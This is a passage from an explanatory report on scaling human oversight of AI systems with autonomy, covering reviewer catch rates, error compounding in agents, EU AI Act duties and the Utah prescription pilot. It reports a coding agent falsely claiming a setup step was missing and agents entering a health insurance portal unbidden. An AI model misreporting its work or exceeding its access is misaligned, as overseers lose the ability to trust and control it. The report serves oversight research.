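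This assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they need about 6,000 clean audits, and if they recognise 15%, they need about 20,000. Auditors are likely to overlook unfamiliar failures, so an audit should compare decisions with later outcomes or other independent evidence wherever possible.

The number of audits needed hardly depends on how many decisions the system makes. For a bank with ten million automated decisions a year, 3,000 audits are a tiny share. A hospital with 1,000 scans a month would need three months to reach that number even if it audited every scan, and a software update could force it to start again. Large deployments can therefore reduce the human effort per decision without weakening this guarantee, while small ones may have to pool their records to get it at all.

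### Errors over many steps

The discussion so far has treated each decision separately, but an autonomous agent may take many steps before anyone checks its work. If each step independently has probability p of error, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Steps before a human check | Error rate of 0.5% per step | Error rate of 5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
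| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% |

This is good support for increasing oversight with autonomy, since more autonomy usually means more steps between checks. Organisations already seem cautious about letting systems run for many steps unchecked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

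Whether a longer run is worth reviewing depends on how the reviewer can check it. If each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of error, a run with an error loses 2,000, and a review has a 15 per cent chance of catching the problem, then reviewing a 20-step run saves about 29 on average, before the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if the reviewer can judge the finished result at a cost of 10, but not if she has to retrace all 20 steps at 2 each, for a total of 40.

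The formula also assumes that any error spoils the run and that errors are independent. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calls its success rates an upper bound, because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Cascades make a bad run worse, but for a given average error rate they also leave more runs with no errors. At 5 per cent per step, a 20-step run has one error on average. If errors always came in bursts of five, about one run in five would contain any, compared with about two in three if errors were independent. It would then make sense to check lightly most of the time and heavily once something has gone wrong.

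*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model of what share of an AI agent's actions a person should review. In the model, errors pass from one action to the next, so harm rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to leave 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. When the harm is 80 per cent of the review cost, that share falls to 8 per cent, and when the harm exceeds the cost, people should review every action. If errors didn't spread, the agent in the first case would need no review.

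These results support setting oversight according to the stakes, but they depend on the assumption that a review removes the harm. With a catch rate of 0.15 and no spreading, the harm would have to be nearly seven times the cost of review before any review was worthwhile.

### When a human should take back control

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model oversight that changes during a task according to what has recently gone wrong. In their example, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown where the script was. They call this invalid attempt an *action incident*. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step. They call this false report a *state incident*.

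In this model, each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents of both kinds, much as one earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. If each incident triggers 0.75 others on average, one initial incident leads to an average of four in total, counting itself. If checking reduces the number triggered to 0.5, the total falls to two. Checking is therefore most valuable soon after an incident, when it can prevent a chain of further ones.

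The supervisor switches between two regimes. Under human direction, a person chooses the work and decides how much effort to spend checking the AI's suggestions. Under autonomous operation, a fixed AI policy does the work with only a small automatic safeguard. In either regime, the supervisor also chooses how urgently to hand over control. In the model, this urgency is a rate, so raising it shortens the average wait but doesn't guarantee an immediate switch. The supervisor tries to balance the quality of the project against human work, checking, instability and handovers.

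Yan and colleagues looked for evidence of such bursts in two archives of agents' work: 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of a benchmark that gives agents competing goals. In both archives, a model that used the history of incidents predicted later ones better than a similar model without it. They call these analyses exploratory. The coding sessions they held back for testing contained only 52 incidents, and the labels were provisional.

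All the results about control come from simulations. The researchers trained a learning algorithm to make the supervisor's choices, with and without a memory of when incidents had happened. The scores below have no natural unit, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Policy | Starts under AI control | Starts under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, and remembers when incidents happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
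| Switches without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never switches | −98.1 | −96.0 |

Switching between human control and delegation, with a memory of recent incidents, did better than staying with either one. But when the task began under human control, switching without that memory did worse than never delegating. A supervisor who hands work back and forth without keeping track of recent incidents may therefore be worse off than one who does all the work themselves.

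The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. In simulations that started under AI control, the human was in charge for 46 per cent of the time in the standard case, 0.9 per cent when incidents triggered half as many others, and 74 per cent when they triggered 50 per cent more than in the standard case. When the fixed cost of human operation rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value, the human share fell from 76 to 14 per cent. Higher handover costs made the supervisor more likely to stay in whichever regime came first. These parameters are assumed, so a company can't use the model to decide how much autonomy to allow until somebody measures them for its own agents.

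The most doubtful assumption is that the supervisor learns of every relevant incident as it happens. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment never reported their AI's decline, and a supervisor like them would have no reason to take over. Yan and colleagues accept that late detection could let incidents accumulate and make sustained supervision more valuable, but leave this for future work. They also exclude emergencies that require an immediate override.

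### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that human supervisors become less capable during a task, whereas that model treats their ability as constant. Someone who uses an agent has to pursue her own goal, approve its actions and foresee their consequences, while it produces text faster than she can read. After many requests for approval she stops paying close attention. Because the agent does the searching and reasoning, she also gets less practice at both and becomes worse at judging its work.

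Training could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, and a tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and confident. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility that could arise without the developer intending it.

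In terms of the cost model, they argue that h, the reviewer's catch rate, falls with use. If the catch rate of the advisory system's reviewer falls from 0.5 to 0.15, the value of each review falls from 5 to 1.5, which is less than its cost of 2. Her employer could spend up to 3 per case on preventing the decline before her reviews cost more than they are worth.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest many ways to keep human oversight effective. Developers could let people review related changes as a batch, or have the system prompt them to state what assumption an approval depends on. Employers could plant known errors and send an overseer who misses them for a break or retraining. They could also schedule regular work without AI, and choose overseers who don't benefit when the output is approved. Breaks, rotation and audits still work after an overseer's judgement has slipped. Mitchell and colleagues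 admit that monitoring an overseer this closely is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to rate her performance.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These differences make adapting harder, but they don't show that people can't learn to do it.

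Critics also say that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. The paper accepts this in part, but argues that using explanations takes the same judgement that using agents weakens, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. Experiments with explanations have had mixed results, which supports the paper's argument.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the remaining objection, that alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the approval of tired overseers could teach systems the wrong lesson. They also think some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve users who want conflicting things.

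The evidence for the decline itself is weak. The paper reviews other research and reports no new measurements. Much of what it cites concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people assigned to oversee it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a more relevant experiment, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks. The experiment shows poor oversight, but not that those people had once been better at it.

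### Which assumptions favour each answer

The cost model can include a limit on autonomy only if it also counts the value of letting the system act at all. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that can act on stored information, check it first or refrain. Checking is worthwhile only in a middle range of stakes. The agent should act without checking below that range and refrain above it, where too much risk remains even after the information passes a check. A check can be worthwhile at any stakes only if it never passes bad information and uses few enough resources.

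The autonomous system in the example has an expected loss of 10 per case without review. Review with a catch rate of 0.15 reduces the loss to 8.5 but costs 2, for a total of 10.5. If an automated decision is worth only 8 more than no decision, the organisation shouldn't automate it, with or without a reviewer. At a catch rate of 0.9, the total would be 3, and automation with review would be worthwhile.

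| Answer | Assumptions that make it right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More oversight as autonomy grows | Losses rise faster than errors fall, and overseers still catch many errors | At 0.5% errors, a catch rate of 0.5 and a loss of 10,000, a review is worth 25 |
| Less oversight as reliability is shown | Losses stay the same, and someone has measured the error rate independently of the reviewer | At 0.5% errors, a catch rate of 0.5 and a loss of 200, a review is worth 0.5 |
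| Oversight set by stakes and reversibility | Error and catch rates vary little, and people can recognise dangerous actions in advance | At 1% errors and a catch rate of 0.5, a review is worth 0.5 if the loss is 100 and 50 if it is 10,000 |
| Most oversight at low autonomy | Catch rates fall sharply as errors become rare and people lose touch with the cases | A review is worth 5 for the advisory system and 1.5 for the autonomous one |
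| A limit on autonomy | Review leaves more expected loss than the automated decision is worth | The remaining loss is 8.5 and the decision is worth 8 |

The catch rate matters in almost every row, and an organisation can measure it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends regularly testing reviewers on planted errors. About 15 planted errors are usually enough to tell a catch rate of 0.5 from one of 0.15. Telling 0.25 from 0.15 takes about 130, and that difference matters in the example, where review is worthwhile only above 0.2. For decisions that have to happen faster than a competent reviewer can judge them, the paper recommends that the system act within preset limits instead of waiting for an approval that can't be a real check.

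## Laws, standards and pilots that tie oversight to autonomy

Lawmakers and regulators have mostly written rules about who must oversee a system and what powers those people need. They have not specified how well overseers must perform, although organisations can measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

### What the EU requires of overseers

The AI Act's main rule on human oversight is Article 14. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

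Article 14 seems to require that oversight grow with both autonomy and risk, but it has no scale for either. It also doesn't specify whether to measure oversight by human time, technical safeguards or both, so a provider could respond to greater autonomy by adding automatic limits instead of reviewers. The article treats low autonomy as a danger too, requiring providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, "in particular" with systems that only inform or recommend.

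Companies don't have to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July called the Digital Omnibus delayed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Head-scan software would normally fall into the later group, because it is a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no change to the article's wording.

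Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The table compares them with earlier results from similar situations.

| What overseers must be able to do | What happened in a comparable case |
|---|---|
| Monitor the system and detect anomalies | One in eight physicians and students reported that a heart-sound AI had got worse as it fell from 90 per cent accuracy to 0 |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training about it cut students' errors of commission by a third, but not their errors of omission |
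| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations didn't stop a biased model from misleading clinicians |
| Disregard or override the output | Professional testers refused 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands |
| Stop the system | Knight Capital's staff had the authority to act, but first removed the code that was working |

These results don't show that such systems would break the law, because the law requires providers to *enable* people to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A system can meet that requirement even if the people who use it usually fail.

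Some of the duties are also more realistic than they look, because Article 14 doesn't confine oversight to the person who handles the case. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time can hardly detect drift, but a hospital could have a safety team look for anomalies in pooled records and leave radiologists to override single outputs.

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because the second crew member added little in Skitka's experiment. The rule covers only the matches that the system reports, not the people it fails to recognise. National or EU law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields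 can do serious harm.

### What deployers must do, and what they may prefer not to know

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

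Teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. But a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to oversight has the time, information or skill to do it.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, read most of these duties as duties of care. A deployer guarantees that it has a monitoring system, but not that the monitoring will prevent harm. They regard the duty to suspend as absolute, but it begins only when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk. This gives deployers an incentive not to look for problems. A hospital that pools its records and finds that errors have doubled may have to switch the software off, while one that never looks can keep using it and plausibly claim ignorance. Reed and colleagues make the same point about regulation in general, and add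 that a single finding of bias could put a bank in breach of several laws at once.

A rule about outcomes would weaken that incentive, because the organisation would be responsible whether or not it had looked. Data protection law comes closer to such a rule. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument. But Reed and colleagues think that regulators soften such rules in practice by treating organisations that followed official guidance more leniently, so the standard falls between reasonable care and an absolute duty.

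Deployers that keep logs for only the six-month minimum may also lose records they need to detect a rise in errors. In the earlier example, detecting a rise from 0.4 to 1 per cent took about 2,800 cases when radiologists caught 30 per cent of the errors. A hospital with 1,000 scans a month would collect that many in under three months. A clinic with 200 a month would need 14 months, and by then it could lawfully have deleted more than half of the logs. Breast screening has a longer delay, since interval cancers can take two years to appear. The Act also requires deployers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue that a screening programme must keep them for longer than six months.

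The AI Act treats banks and other financial institutions as having fulfilled their duty to monitor AI if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. How closely anyone checks a credit-scoring system may therefore depend on rules that predate the Act.

### How a company could show that oversight works

Companies usually want a technical standard that spells out what a broad legal duty means in practice. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In July 2026, Reed and his colleagues still described these standards as yet to be developed. In the meantime, national authorities can offer their own advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

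Langer and colleagues describe tests that regulators might eventually use, ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. The experiments take much more work. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a system has a stop button and that overseers have attended a course, but measuring the share of errors that overseers catch requires planting known errors and counting how many they find.

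The earlier example of a realistic test had 50 errors among 2,500 outputs. Reviewers would need about 83 hours to check them all at two minutes per output. If they caught 40 of the errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 66 to 90 per cent.

It's also unclear who should do the testing. A provider can test its interface on volunteers, but it doesn't know how many cases a deployer will give each reviewer per hour. The deployer knows the workload but may not know which errors the system tends to make. Articles 14 and 26 divide oversight duties between the two but don't require either to measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

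Reed and his colleagues criticise the Act's detailed list of processes for a related reason. A regulator can check whether a company has completed each process without judging whether the process made the system safer. One advantage of a checklist is that companies know in advance how to pass. A test of effectiveness needs a pass mark, and no single catch rate would suit both a system that sorts job applications and one that looks for bleeding in the brain.

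### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, has less confidence in overseers than Article 14 implies. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions about automated decisions, including that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, that humans and machines work better together, and that people can make up for a defective algorithm.

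Some of its most useful cases concern authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but targets rewarded them for the number they issued. Training these people to spot errors would have done little good because, in Gaube and colleagues' terms, they could have detected a wrong output and still had strong reasons not to act on it.

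The EDPS also wants deployers to presume that a decision is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to oversee the system as if it acted alone. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but often followed the tool. Under this presumption, a system's autonomy depends on how people use it and can rise without any change to the software.

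Reed and his colleagues think instead that a system which only presents information does not change who is responsible, and that organisations should counter rubber-stamping through training and internal procedures. The EDPS has the stronger case, since several experiments found that training and instructions did little to prevent rubber-stamping. The EDPS's presumption is hard to apply, though, because a deployer would have to decide how much reliance counts as heavy. In Spain, an audit found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Like clinicians' override rates, that figure means little unless someone knows which recommendations were wrong.

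For systems that make too many decisions to review individually, the EDPS accepts sampling but warns of two drawbacks. Reviewers find an error only after the decision has taken effect, and people whose cases fall outside the sample get no protection from the review. If a benefits agency reviews a random 5 per cent of its decisions, about 95 per cent of its wrong decisions will go unreviewed, although the sample may reveal a fault that the agency can then correct for everyone. The EDPS recommends larger samples where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and samples that represent different groups of people.

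The EDPS paper lists the idea that explanations improve oversight as a mistaken assumption, but later says that systems should be able to explain their decisions. Both positions can be defended, since an explanation that people can check may help them, but the paper doesn't distinguish such explanations from others. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so it creates no new duties.

### Rules for agents

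Rules that assume a person can consider each decision are hard to apply to AI agents. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, including one on human oversight. Under that principle, people should make decisions at defined points, because they can't approve every action in a long chain. Those points depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. If an agent proves reliable, its developer and deployer may relax the approval requirements and give it more autonomy.

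Singapore's own 2026 framework for agentic AI, from its Infocomm Media Development Authority, is more specific about where those points should be. It calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and wherever the user has set a boundary. This ties oversight mainly to stakes, and should leave people with fewer, weightier decisions than if they had to approve every command. Three of these triggers depend mostly on what the agent is about to do, but someone or something has to recognise behaviour as unusual before it can be referred for approval.

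Whether an agent has earned autonomy depends on what counts as proof. Suppose a user approves 1,000 of an agent's actions in a row. If she would have recognised every harmful action, this rules out a rate of harmful actions above 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If she would have caught only 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the upper limit rises to 2.2 per cent. Under the principle, developers should use data on the agent's performance, but those data also depend on the reviewer, as the correction rates in *The Digital Apprentice* do.

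Reed and his colleagues want regulators to rely less on reviewing individual outputs afterward. An agent may not repeat a mistake in the same form, and its account of its own reasoning may be wrong, so a reviewer who studies one failure learns little about the next. They propose that reviewers observe the system while it operates, with immediate access to its logs, test results and documentation. Reviewers would also need a clear way to escalate problems and possibly the authority to suspend the system.

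Faster access would help with some failures. OpenAI took at least a month to learn that its agents had entered an Australian health insurance portal. But the proposal relies on monitoring, which people have long been known to do badly when little happens. Reed and his colleagues accept that only automation could watch at this scale, and they cite a review for Britain's financial regulator that recommended supervision by AI agents. Somebody would then have to notice if the supervising AI failed, which is the same problem Bainbridge raised about alarms.

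Live monitoring also can't replace all later review. The decline of the Pennsylvania algorithm, for example, became visible only once patients' outcomes were known.

They also suggest that agents should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, based on a careful and competent driver. Most work has no agreed measure of performance, so they suggest that professionals judge the AI as they judge their peers. This can work for ordinary mistakes, but it is slow for rare ones. If a competent adviser makes errors in 1 per cent of cases, her peers would have to check about 300 of the AI's cases in a row and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that it does no worse.

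### Utah's first 250 prescriptions

In Utah's 2026 pilot of AI prescription renewals, physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acted alone.

By the same calculation as for clean audits, 250 correct renewals in a row rule out an error rate above about 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.988²⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The system could still get up to about 120 of the next 10,000 renewals in that class wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the errors. Renewing a prescription for 30 days instead of 90 is a nuisance, but renewing a drug that has started to damage a patient's kidneys could be serious.

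The calculation assumes that the physicians recognise every error. The next table shows how likely they are to find no errors in a batch if they recognise fewer.

| True error rate | They recognise every error | They recognise half | They recognise 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 29% | 53% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% | 29% | 69% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 8% | 47% |

If physicians recognise half of the errors, a batch in which they find none rules out only error rates above 2.4 per cent. If they recognise 15 per cent, it rules out only rates above 7.9 per cent. Utah could find out how many errors its physicians miss by planting some wrong renewals among the 250.

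Testing each class separately is sensible because the system might handle blood-pressure drugs well and blood thinners badly, but it gives a poor system several chances to pass. If the system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases in each of ten classes, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one class produces a batch with no errors, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Combining the classes would give 2,500 cases, and finding no errors in them would rule out an average error rate above 0.12 per cent, but that average could obscure a dangerous weakness in one class.

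The renewal requests that matter most are probably those the system should refuse. If 10 per cent of requests are unsuitable for renewal, a batch of 250 contains about 25 of them. A system that wrongly approves up to 11 per cent of unsuitable requests could still handle all 25 correctly. A batch with more unsuitable requests would be a better test than a larger batch of ordinary ones.

A clean batch also covers only the system and the patients of that period, so the 250 reviews become weaker evidence if the software is updated or the mix of patients changes. To keep the assurance up to date, someone would have to keep checking a random sample after the physicians step back.

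### Who has to measure the catch rate

The rules and proposals differ in how they would scale oversight, but they have a common gap.

| Rule or proposal | How oversight should change | Evidence it relies on | Must anyone measure the catch rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | In proportion to risk, autonomy and context | Design, instructions, qualified staff, monitoring and logs | No |
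| EDPS paper | Advisory systems get the same scrutiny as autonomous ones if people rely on them heavily | Audits of how people use the system, and samples | No, though it recommends tests of oversight |
| Principles from the Singapore meeting | Less approval as an agent proves reliable, and more where actions are risky or irreversible | The agent's performance | No, they are not binding |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Approval at points set mainly by stakes | Defined checkpoints | No, it is voluntary |
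| Reed and colleagues | From later review to live monitoring as autonomy grows | Logs, test results and documentation | Not part of the proposal |
| Utah pilot | Less review after a first batch in each drug class | Physicians' review of 250 renewals | Not through the review itself |

Airport security shows that routine measurement is possible. Threat Image Projection software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into screeners' X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep overseers attentive. Planted errors may only make people more likely to object, so an employer should also track false alarms.

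The technique would take little time in a hospital. If a radiology department read 1,000 scans a month and planted five known errors per 1,000, it would plant 60 in a year, and reading them would take about two hours in total. If radiologists caught 30 of the 60, the department's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 37 to 63 per cent. Estimates for individual radiologists, who might see only a few planted errors each, would be too imprecise to compare. Preparing realistic errors would take longer than reading them, and the department would have to keep planted findings out of patients' records.
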